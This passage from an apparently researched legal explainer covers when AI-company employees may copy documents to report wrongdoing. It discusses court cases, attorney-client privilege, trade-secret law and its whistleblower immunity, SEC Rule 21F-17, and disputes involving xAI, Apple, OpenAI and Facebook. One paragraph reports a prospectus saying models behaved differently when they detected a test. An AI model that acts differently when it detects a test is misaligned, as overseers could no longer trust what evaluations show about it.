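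That reasoning would help an AI employee whose company had, for example, lied about safety testing to win a federal contract. It is less useful elsewhere, because many whistleblower laws don't require people to hand over evidence when they report.

*Erhart v. BofI* is the most encouraging case for employees. Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, reported what he believed was unlawful conduct to the bank's management and its regulators. The bank fired him, he sued in October 2015, and the bank brought claims against him. In an early ruling, the trial court decided that his confidentiality agreement did not apply to communications with the government. According to vLex's *California Federal Court Permits Former Bank Internal Auditor's Whistleblower Claims To Proceed*, the court also accepted that an employee may be able to use limited self-help as far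 as necessary to support the allegations. The ruling allowed his defences to proceed but did not approve everything he had taken.

A jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million in 2022, and the Southern District of California upheld the verdict in *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023). The judge described a three-week trial that pitted Erhart's word against that of the bank's employees, including senior managers, and the jury believed Erhart. All six of the bank's counterclaims failed, according to the press release *Whistleblower Wins Jury Verdict Against BofI Federal Bank* (2022).

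The bank appealed and lost again. In *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel rejected its argument that it would have fired anyone who failed to return from medical leave, because it had no evidence of having done so to anyone else. The panel also held that the jury could treat the bank's lawsuits against Erhart's mother and former girlfriend as a sign of its hostility towards him. But the panel did not rule on the documents he took, and its decision is not binding precedent. Other employees can cite Erhart's success, which took more than nine years, as an example but not as appellate authority for copying files.

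### When taking documents becomes a crime

Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk for the school board in North Bergen, New Jersey, faced criminal charges for doing roughly what Quinlan had done. She worked for a team that assessed children with learning disabilities. In 2009 she sued the board for discrimination and for retaliating against her complaints about pay and working conditions. During discovery her lawyer gave the board copies of documents she had taken from its files. The board reported this to the county prosecutor, and in 2012 a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct.

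In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (Patterson, 2015), the state alleged that Saavedra had taken 367 confidential student records, including 69 originals. The records included a parent's bank statement and a list of appointments with the school psychiatrist that named the students. Saavedra argued that the Quinlan decision had made it lawful to take documents for a discrimination case. A majority of the court disagreed and let the prosecution go ahead. Justice Patterson wrote that Quinlan was about when an employer may punish an employee and gave nobody immunity from criminal law. She repeated Quinlan's warning that "the risk of self-help is high".

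The ruling did not find Saavedra guilty. At trial she could still argue that she honestly believed she had a right to take the papers, which is a defence to theft in New Jersey. Justice Albin dissented, partly because he thought the court's balancing test was so vague that people could not tell beforehand where "the line separating lawful from unlawful conduct" lay.

Two features of the case would seldom apply at an AI company. Only public servants can commit official misconduct, and the theft charge was stronger because the originals were missing, which left the board without its own copy. An engineer who copies a file leaves the original in place, but she could still be prosecuted under other laws if the file contains trade secrets.

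Patterson also listed what Saavedra could have done lawfully. Before suing, she could have asked a judge to order the board to preserve evidence, if she could show a real risk that it would be lost. After suing, she could have requested the records in discovery, and a judge could have removed the children's names or restricted who saw the records. These options work well for someone planning a lawsuit but are much less useful to an engineer who has no claim to bring.

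Employers' reluctance to tolerate self-help is easier to understand given that the files often held information about people and companies with no part in the dispute. Niswander's files contained policyholders' personal details, Quinlan's had her colleagues' Social Security numbers, Cafasso's held other contractors' trade secrets, and Saavedra's described children's special education services. A safety team's files could similarly include users' private conversations with a chatbot.

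### Privileged documents

A privileged document is a confidential communication with a lawyer for legal advice, which courts generally protect from disclosure. At an AI company, it might be an email asking the legal department whether releasing a model would break a state law, or the lawyer's reply. Employees have the weakest justification for keeping these documents, even though they may be the most damaging to the company because they can show that managers knew about a problem.

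Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so an employee can't waive it on its behalf, even if she wrote the email herself or received it properly. Sending a privileged email to a journalist or an agency doesn't necessarily make it usable in court, and doing so gives the employer a strong argument that she went too far. When Gould listed what Cafasso had taken, he put attorney-client communications first, before the trade secrets and a patent application under a government secrecy order. One of her court filings also contained privileged material, and she had to refile without it after General Dynamics objected.

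An employee who keeps privileged documents can also lose her lawyer. In California, a lawyer who receives material that obviously seems privileged must stop reading once that is clear and tell the other side. In *Clark v. Superior Court* (2011), a California appeals court upheld an order removing a former VeriSign executive's law firm from his case because the firm had read privileged documents that he kept when he left the company.

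The privilege covers communications, not the facts behind them. If the engineer told a company lawyer that the biology filter failed half the time, her message may be privileged, but the failure rate is not, and neither is an ordinary test report that somebody later attached to the message. Copying a lawyer into a routine email doesn't make it privileged. The privilege doesn't protect communications that further a crime or fraud, but a judge decides whether that exception applies. An employee who finds what looks like legal advice would do better to leave it where it is and tell her own lawyer that it exists, without repeating what it says.

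### An email, a folder and a set of model weights

The judges in these cases repeatedly considered how the employee got the document, how relevant it was, how much she took, who received it and how much the taking could harm the employer. These factors lead to quite different answers for three things that an AI company's employee might want to keep.

Suppose the engineer received a two-page evaluation summary by email as part of her job. It shows the filter failing half the time, although the company has said publicly that the filter works. If she shows the summary only to her lawyer or to an agency with power over the subject, her case for document self-help is about as strong as such cases get. She didn't go looking for the summary, it is short and entirely relevant, and the disclosure does the company limited harm, particularly if the summary leaves out the prompts that defeated the filter.

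She could still lose her job for forwarding the summary to a private account, which would break nearly any company's rules. Quinlan, too, copied a single relevant document that she had received through her work. The New Jersey court protected her use of it in her lawsuit but said the company could have dismissed her for copying it. The employee's company would also argue that she could have written down the date, sender, title and failure rate, so that a lawyer or agency could ask for the original. That is a good argument if the original will still exist when they ask. If the company deletes email after ninety days, she has a better reason for making a copy. But none of the five cases was decided on the basis of automatic deletion, so she would be asking a court to accept a fairly new argument.

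Downloading the safety team's whole folder would put her in a position similar to Cafasso's. She may have had proper access to all of it and sincerely believed it contained proof. But she could not explain why she needed each document, and the folder would probably hold legal advice, colleagues' personal information and methods for getting past safeguards on other models. A large download is also easy for a security team to spot.

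The engineer would be in a stronger position if she opened the folder, picked out the six reports on the biology filter and left the rest. She could reasonably argue that someone who expects to lose access that afternoon can't read four thousand files, and may not know which of them will matter until the company has given its version of events. But Cafasso was short of time too, and that didn't help her.

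Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An employee might want them so that an outside expert could repeat the test that worried her. Even if her job gave her access, every other consideration would weigh against her keeping a copy. The weights are far more than she needs to prove that a test failed. If they leaked, the company could lose much of what it spent on training, and people who want to misuse the model could obtain it. No sensible recipient would want to store them for her. A regulator or court that needs to check the result can order the developer to provide access to the model and the original test logs, and her note of which test to repeat would be enough for them to know what to request.

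## When does keeping a document become a trade-secret claim?

A company whose employee keeps a confidential file can often sue under trade-secret law as well as for breach of contract. A trade-secret claim can cost the employee more, and the company can also bring one against people who never signed an agreement, such as a journalist or new employer who receives the file. Serious cases are crimes. Congress has given whistleblowers immunity from these laws, but only for certain confidential disclosures about suspected lawbreaking.

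### What the company has to prove

The main federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who misappropriates it if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Any commercial AI model would meet that condition.

Almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret under the definitions in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the official text of Title 18 of the US Code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. An AI developer that restricts access to its files and makes staff sign confidentiality agreements will usually meet the first requirement.

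A person can misappropriate a secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. Acquisition counts if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained the secret by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The company therefore doesn't have to show that anyone published the file or gave it to a rival. If an engineer sends a test report to her private account against company rules, the company can argue that she misappropriated it by sending it.

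If the company gave her the report for her work, she could reasonably argue that she acquired it lawfully and that merely keeping something is not on the statute's list. A copy that nobody else has seen is also still secret. The company would reply that she had permission to read the report on its systems, but that making a private copy was a new and improper acquisition. Her argument would be much weaker if she had found the report by searching folders she had no reason to open.

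California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act defines misappropriation in nearly the same words (Counsel Stack, *California § 3426.1*, 2026). The act also preserves contract claims (Justia, *Uniform Trade Secrets Act*, 2010), so a company that fails to prove a trade secret can still win damages for breach of the confidentiality agreement.

### Which safety records are likely to qualify?

Model weights are the clearest example of a trade secret at an AI company, because they would save a competitor the cost of training. Details of a model's architecture and training methods are nearly as clear. Whether test results qualify depends on what they reveal. A rival might learn from detailed scores which training method worked, and could use a record of failed experiments to avoid repeating them.

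The bare fact that a biology filter fails half the time is harder to classify. The company would have to show that the fact is valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it. Showing that disclosure would be embarrassing isn't enough. The company might argue that a rival would use the failure rate to win over customers, or would learn from it which filter designs to avoid.

An incident report's technical appendix might describe exactly how a user defeated a safeguard, which could well be a trade secret. But the page listing which managers heard about the problem, and when, has little value to a competitor. An employee who wants to prove that the company knew of a danger may therefore need only the part least likely to be a trade secret, though both parts are usually in the same file.

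### Damages, seizure and prison

A court can order an employee to return the files and stop using them. Under the remedies provisions on govinfo, it can also award the company its actual losses plus any profit the employee made that those losses don't already cover, or make her pay a reasonable royalty instead. If she showed the files only to a lawyer, the loss and the profit may both be close to zero. But if the court finds that she acted wilfully and maliciously, it can award up to twice the damages on top and make her pay the company's legal fees. If the company brought its claim in bad faith, the court can make it pay her legal fees.

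In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order federal officers to seize a device without warning its owner. The company must show, among other things, that the owner would otherwise hide or destroy the material. The court must normally hold a hearing within seven days of the order. The company can sue up to three years after it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it, so an employee who hears no complaint when she leaves may still face a claim much later.

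The criminal offence, in section 1832 of Title 18, is harder to prove. Prosecutors must show that an engineer knowingly took, copied or possessed the secret without authorisation, or attempted to. They must also show that she meant to convert it to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and that she intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years. An engineer who gives a test report to a regulator normally doesn't intend anyone to profit from it. She is at greater risk if she is about to join a rival, because prosecutors could then identify someone who stood to profit.

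Section 1831 covers economic espionage, which means taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents. It carries up to fifteen years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that section 1831, unlike section 1832, does not require awareness that the owner will be injured.

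Prosecutors and employers have also used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, which applies to someone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. The Supreme Court narrowed that phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his motive was improper. An engineer who downloads a report from a folder her own account can open is therefore unlikely to break this law, even if company policy forbids the download. She could break it, however, by using a colleague's password to open a folder that her own account can't.

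The ruling didn't affect trade-secret law, contracts or state computer-crime laws. The Digital Media Law Project's *Trade Secrets Law in California* lists sections 499c and 502 of the state's Penal Code among the criminal laws that may apply to stolen trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit has read section 502 to cover people who log in with a valid password and then take data without permission.

### The immunity for confidential reports

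Under Section 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, people who disclose trade secrets in certain ways can't be held civilly or criminally liable under any federal or state trade-secret law. A disclosure outside court must meet all of the conditions listed in the text on govinfo.

The employee must make the disclosure "in confidence". A private submission to an agency meets this requirement, but a social media post addressed to the same agency does not.

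The employee must make the disclosure to a lawyer, not necessarily her own, or "directly or indirectly" to a federal, state or local government official. The official doesn't have to work for an agency that regulates the subject. Before 2016 the section protected only reports to a government body with "lawful authority with respect to that violation", but Congress dropped that condition. The change helps AI employees in particular, since it is often unclear which agency, if any, has power over a dangerous model.

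The disclosure must also be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The violation need only be "suspected", so she can turn out to be wrong. Because "investigating" counts, she can show a lawyer the document before deciding whether to report anything. "Solely" is the riskiest word for her, because the company could argue that she had a second purpose if she also mentioned the document while negotiating her severance pay or used it in a new job.

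The immunity also covers disclosing a trade secret in a court filing, if the employee files it under seal so that the public can't read it. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files any document containing it under seal and doesn't otherwise disclose it without a court order.

Since 11 May 2016, employers have had to give notice of the immunity in any new or updated agreement with an employee, contractor or consultant about trade secrets or confidential information. A reference to a company policy on reporting suspected violations is enough. A company that gives no notice can still sue, but it can't recover the extra damages or its legal fees under the federal Act from that person.

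### What the immunity leaves out

The immunity doesn't cover a report about a danger that involves no suspected violation of law. An engineer who believes a release is reckless but lawful, for example, would not be covered. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example might still qualify, because she only needs to suspect a violation, and a false public statement about testing could be fraud.

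The section doesn't cover disclosures to journalists either, or to independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, though they are often the people best able to publicise a problem or check it. It apparently also excludes foreign bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, since it names only federal, state and local officials. An outsider who accepts a file may also be liable if she has reason to know that the employee obtained it improperly. The text doesn't clearly allow even a lawyer to share a test log with an expert she needs to interpret it. European Union law is broader and provides a defence for revealing misconduct in the public interest.

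California law doesn't obviously fill these gaps. Its trade-secret act ends with a sentence preserving people's ability to "report improper activities of a private business". That sentence doesn't create a general defence, because it only limits the section it appears in, which deals with disclosures to competitors in official proceedings.

It is less clear whether the immunity covers copying. The section protects "the disclosure of a trade secret", while the definition of misappropriation lists acquisition, disclosure and use separately. A company could argue that Congress deliberately left acquisition out of the immunity. The section also doesn't authorise otherwise unlawful acts, such as "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

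The employee's best reply is that she can't hand over a document without first having a copy. If the immunity covered only the delivery, a company could defeat it in nearly every case by suing over the download. The warning about unlawful access also seems to concern people who break into files, so it is a weak argument against someone who copied a report she was allowed to read. Reading the immunity to cover copying fits the purpose of the section better, but an employee who relies on that reading is taking a risk.

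The immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law. It does not expressly protect an employee from a claim that she breached her confidentiality agreement, although some courts have refused to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers who took a limited number of relevant papers. It also does not stop the company from firing her.

### Who has to prove it?

The first reported decision on the immunity went against the employee. The insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus after cameras recorded him leaving its building with documents. He said he had given them to his lawyer to investigate suspected wrongdoing, and asked the court to dismiss the claim immediately.

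In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to accept Loftus's whistleblower immunity defence, explaining that the "record lack[ed] facts to support or reject" it at that stage (National Law Review, *First Circuit Court Clarifies Immunity Defense Burden Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*). The judge treated immunity as an affirmative defence, which means the employee has to prove that he more likely than not met the conditions (The NJ Employment Law Firm Blog, *Federal Trade Secrets Law Grants Immunity to Employees Who Act as Whistleblowers*). The judge also ordered Loftus to return the documents and destroy all copies (Lexis Legal News, 2016).

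CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) criticised the decision, arguing that Congress had meant to spare whistleblowers the expense and strain of defending a trade-secret lawsuit, and that an employee who must first gather evidence and argue over it has already lost much of that benefit. But a company's complaint won't normally reveal whether an employee gave every document to a lawyer or kept some for another purpose, so the judge needed someone to supply that information. If the lawyer had promptly made a dated record of what he received, it might have settled the point cheaply.

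An employee can win early if the company's own account of events shows that the immunity applies. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed an employer's trade-secret claim because the former employee had disclosed the documents to her lawyers, under a discovery order, in a workplace discrimination suit. There is little other guidance. Foley's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* found only two reported cases directly addressing the immunity, with different outcomes. Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update*, which discussed a later Georgia case, *Argos USA v. Young*, still counted only a handful of cases.

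### xAI's claims over departing engineers

The best-known trade-secret suits in the AI industry involve people who changed jobs, not whistleblowers. They still show how a company responds when it finds that someone copied files, and that the law can treat that person and their new employer differently.

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away eight employees to obtain secrets about xAI's data centres and Grok. Belanger (2026) reported in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* that two of them had admitted taking confidential information, including source code. xAI accused others of much less, such as keeping work chats on their devices.

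Judge Rita Lin thought xAI was trying to hold OpenAI responsible for what its recruits had done before they joined. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that xAI alleged, among other things, that an engineer had moved source code to a personal device shortly after accepting OpenAI's offer. She wrote before the hearing that, without facts suggesting he had used the code in his new job, the claim was "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

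The judge dismissed xAI's complaint in February 2026 but let the company try again. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that in June she dismissed the new version for good, calling further attempts "futile". xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to reveal secrets, or knew that he might have done so. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a job candidate about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

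The individuals were in a worse position. In the February order, Lin wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees". xAI had already sued Li separately, alleging that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. It obtained a temporary injunction that kept him from taking the OpenAI job, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Belanger reported that the FBI was also investigating him. Sarah Tishler, a litigator following the case, pointed out that prosecutors could use any answers he gave in the civil suit, but xAI could ask the court to draw conclusions from his silence if he refused to answer.

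Lin's remark about possession therefore offers little reassurance to an employee who keeps files, because it concerned OpenAI's liability. She did not rule that the engineers were free to keep what they had. The allegation about work chats shows that a company can mention someone in a complaint over very little, although Lin found nothing to suggest that those employees had shared secrets with OpenAI.

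### Apple's examination of a retained laptop

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees who had joined OpenAI. One was Chang Liu, an engineer who had left Apple in January after eight years. Apple alleges that they took secrets about its hardware to help OpenAI build its own devices. OpenAI denies this.

Liu kept using an Apple-issued MacBook after he left Apple. OpenAI eventually handed it over, and Apple had it forensically examined. According to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026), Apple told the court that Liu had downloaded a confidential circuit schematic and used it in his new job. Apple also said the laptop showed that he sent a colleague instructions for destroying evidence, which she agreed to follow. OpenAI replied that he had opened the documents to help former colleagues with their work for Apple, and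 that the documents had nothing to do with his job at OpenAI.

Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI on 13 October to hand over some records quickly. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported that at a hearing the next day he said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's information, but called Apple's request to inspect every device holding its secrets a "huge ask". The two sides then reached an agreement, which he approved on 16 October. Under its terms, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), the defendants may not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, must preserve evidence, and must give Apple's expert forensic images of the devices and accounts that hold Apple's material. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple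 Trade Secrets [Report]*, reported that fourteen employees were affected.

Davila has not ruled on whether anyone took a trade secret. By late October he had ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its employees' devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

A safety employee who keeps a work laptop, or saves one report to her own phone, could face the same kind of examination. A forensic image, which is a complete copy of a device's storage, can show when she copied each file and where she sent it. If she copied a single report and sent it only to her lawyer, the image could support her claim to immunity. It could also expose messages to journalists and colleagues. Deleting any of these files or messages once she expects a dispute could be spoliation.

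### Why companies are strict

OpenAI made a similar accusation hours before the October hearing. It said an employee who had since returned to Apple had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" about an unreleased device to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. Both companies treat having their files in a private account as a serious threat.

Espionage gives AI developers another reason to worry about employees copying files. In March 2024, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China. They alleged that he had copied data into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account. A whistleblower might save a test report the same way. A security team can't tell from the upload alone whether the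 file is going to a regulator or a foreign government, and by the time the team finds out, a foreign government may already have it.

Trade-secret law also gives companies a reason to be strict, because a company that lets staff take files home may later struggle to prove that it took reasonable measures to protect them. OpenAI made this kind of argument against Apple, blaming their dispute on Apple's "sloppy procedures" for data security and departing employees. An AI developer that took no action over a whistleblower's download could expect a rival's lawyers to raise it in a later case.

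These reasons are much weaker when an employee has sent only a short test summary to a government agency, but the company's lawyers may have to decide whether to sue before they know what she took.

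## What do the SEC's whistleblower rules protect?

An employee can claim the trade-secret immunity only if she suspects that someone has broken a law. Few laws forbid a company to release a dangerous model, but the law does forbid misleading investors about one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what companies tell investors, bars employers from impeding staff who want to contact it. It has fined both private and public companies over agreements that might impede them.

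### When a safety problem becomes a securities problem

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, prohibits making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact when the omission makes other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Shares in a private company are securities too, so the rule covers what an AI developer tells venture capital funds.

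Suppose the company whose biology filter failed half the time tells investors that the filter blocks nearly every dangerous request. The engineer who tested it has something to report to the SEC, even if no law sets a standard for filters. She would need the statement to investors, the test result, and some sign that the people responsible for the statement knew about the result. The statement is in a prospectus or a fundraising presentation, but the test result and the sign that they knew about it may be in a chat whose messages are automatically deleted.

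Many safety concerns won't involve a securities violation. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, so a company doesn't violate that part merely by telling investors nothing about its filter. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague assurances, such as a promise to take safety seriously, because no reasonable investor relies on them.

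A shareholder lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows how much an internal memo can matter. In March 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Senior executives received a memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, the list of things that could hurt the business, had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue, reasoning that warning of a possible event can mislead people if the event has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

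The SEC has applied the same reasoning to a private AI company. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors, who charged him at the same time, alleged that the automation rate was close to zero and that contract workers completed the purchases by hand. An employee with access to the internal figures could have seen the discrepancy long before an investor.

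Developers that sell shares to the public make many more statements of this kind. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October, before its stock market listing. The filing has 93 pages of risk factors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One is that Anthropic's models may develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. In the letter at the front, the founders say Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards.

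The State of AI, a news site, argued that a company's statements about danger carry a different weight in a prospectus, because management is legally liable for them. But frank warnings also protect the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis noted in Fortune that Anthropic tells investors its monitoring doesn't cover all of its deployments and its models have behaved differently when they detect a test (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*). An Anthropic employee who finds an unmonitored deployment would have a weak securities complaint, because investors already know about such gaps. Her complaint would be much stronger if she could show that a safeguard the prospectus describes as working had failed.

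### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. Paragraph (a) forbids anyone, including an employer, to interfere with a person's direct contact with the SEC's staff about a possible securities law violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact breaks the rule, except for agreements that protect certain information from a client's dealings with a lawyer. If an employee contacts the SEC's staff, paragraph (b) lets them talk to her without first asking her company's lawyers. *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), was current to June 2026.

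An agreement can break the rule even if it never silenced anyone. In the first case of this kind, the SEC (2015) charged KBR, a Houston engineering firm that made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement. The statement warned that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC found no instance of KBR stopping an employee from contacting the agency, but thought the warning might discourage people from doing so. KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording. Like most other companies that settled such cases, it neither admitted nor denied the charge.

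The rule also binds private companies, which most AI developers were when they wrote their current agreements. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, $225,000. Its separation agreements had made some departing staff give up any whistleblower award, the share of a penalty that the SEC pays to people whose information leads to a successful case. *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the company had only 236 employees and that its agreements also contained seemingly standard language preserving the right to report. The SEC treated the award waiver as an impediment to reporting even though employees could still talk to the agency.

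Later that month the SEC (2023) announced a $10 million penalty against D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm whose terms for employees resembled those OpenAI offered departing staff. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co., L.P.* (2023), new recruits promised not to give outsiders confidential information, which included anything that could reasonably be expected to harm the firm. To collect deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees had to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. One former employee was at first discouraged from talking to the SEC.

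D. E. Shaw had tried to fix the problem years earlier. In 2017 it emailed all staff to say that no agreement or policy stopped them from giving regulators information, including documents. It put similar language in its policies, which staff had to acknowledge every year. But it didn't revise its employment agreements until 2019, or the declaration for departing employees until 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The SEC penalised the firm anyway. An AI company with a generous whistleblower policy may therefore still be breaking the rule if the contracts its staff signed are stricter.

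In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay even more, $18 million, in a case about clients rather than employees. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the firm regularly asked retail clients to sign agreements if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the SEC themselves.

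In September 2024, seven public companies, including the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion, settled with the SEC on the same day for a total of just over $3 million. Like Monolith, they had made employees give up whistleblower awards. Acadia Healthcare, a hospital operator, paid the most, about $1.4 million. Either sum would be trivial for a leading AI developer, but a settlement also requires the company to tell former employees that they are free to talk, which may matter more to them.

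### How far the SEC will take the rule

In January 2025, two affiliated investment firms, both called Two Sigma, agreed to pay $90 million to settle an SEC case that mostly concerned their computer trading models. Staff had identified serious weaknesses in the controls on those models by 2019, but the firms did not deal with them properly until 2023. The SEC also found that Two Sigma had made departing employees declare that they had filed no complaints with government agencies. The case is unusually close to what an AI safety employee might report, although the weaknesses put clients' money at risk rather than the public.

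Paul Atkins became the SEC's chairman that April. He has long criticised large penalties on companies, arguing that shareholders end up paying them. The rule has not changed, but an employee shouldn't count on the agency to act over a contract's wording, as it did in 2024.

Lawyers have also questioned how far the SEC's authority under the rule extends. After the seven settlements, Bishop raised the issue in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, and an article in The National Law Review questioned whether the agency's power extends to every "person". Congress told the SEC to pay awards and banned retaliation, but it didn't expressly forbid restrictive contracts, and the SEC added that prohibition itself. Nearly every company has settled, so few judges have considered the argument. AI developers have large legal budgets, and one might decide to test it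 in court.

For preserving evidence, the most important question is whether an employer breaks the rule by cutting off access to records. Cooley's *What does it mean to impede a whistleblower's ability to communicate* discusses a 2022 case against David Hansen, a co-founder of NS8, a private company that made fraud-detection software. After an employee raised concerns about a possible securities violation, Hansen helped limit the employee's access to the company's IT systems. The SEC treated that as impeding the employee, and Hansen settled. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she did not think the order showed how losing access had stopped anyone from communicating with the agency. An employee locked out of a test log could cite the case, but a settlement doesn't bind a court, and a company can usually offer a security reason for restricting access.

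### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* published a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman. The whistleblowers, who had already filed a formal complaint with the agency, alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements broke Rule 21F-17. They said the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said the agreements made staff waive whistleblower awards. Monolith had paid $225,000 ten months earlier over the same kind of term.

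The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce every agreement containing a confidentiality clause, tell past and present staff about their rights, and pay a fine for each improper agreement. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has sponsored many whistleblower laws, raised the matter with both the SEC and OpenAI.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. It also said that it considered debate about the technology essential and had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. This response did not address the alleged consent requirement or the waiver of awards. After D. E. Shaw, a separate policy was also not a full answer to terms in a contract. OpenAI later revised its whistleblower policy, and Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, linked the revision to concerns that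 AI start-ups were ignoring rules that apply to every company.

No SEC order against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. Outsiders can infer little from this, because the agency doesn't normally confirm that it has received a complaint or announce that it has closed an investigation without charges.

A complaint like this one needs much less evidence than a complaint about a model, because the contract is the proof. An employee doesn't have to search anyone's files for it. Section 432 of the California Labor Code entitles her to a copy, on request, of any document she signed to get or keep her job. She can give the contract to the SEC even if one of its terms forbids her to reveal that it exists, as OpenAI's exit papers did.

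### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, used the SEC's programme to report a product's effects on its users. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from an internal network open to much of the staff, mostly by photographing her screen. Lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, then helped her file at least eight complaints. In each, she compared the company's public statements with its own research and argued that the difference had misled investors.

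One of the complaints concerned hate speech. Facebook regularly reported that its software had found more than 90% of the hate speech it removed before any user flagged it. An internal document estimated that the company took action on as little as 3 to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be correct, since the first counts only posts that Facebook took down. But an investor who saw only the first might well think the company was catching nearly all hate speech. An AI developer could create the same impression by publishing how often its filter catches known attacks but not how often new ones succeed in its internal tests.

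Facebook said that the documents had been taken out of context, and that the better measure was how often users saw hate speech, which was falling. The SEC has not publicly charged Facebook over Haugen's complaints. But she also gave the documents to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*, and senators questioned her about them in October 2021. Without the documents, Facebook could simply have denied her account, as Microsoft later did with the claim about Bing.

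Facebook did not sue Haugen, so no court decided whether she was entitled to copy what she did. She had taken far more than any one complaint required, and Mary Cafasso had lost to General Dynamics in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, after copying on a similar scale. Haugen had stronger reasons than Cafasso for many of her choices, since she selected research on particular subjects. Facebook also had a practical reason not to sue, because a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the documents. That concern may not deter a company from suing an unknown engineer who copied a report on one filter.

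### Communicating, gathering and getting paid

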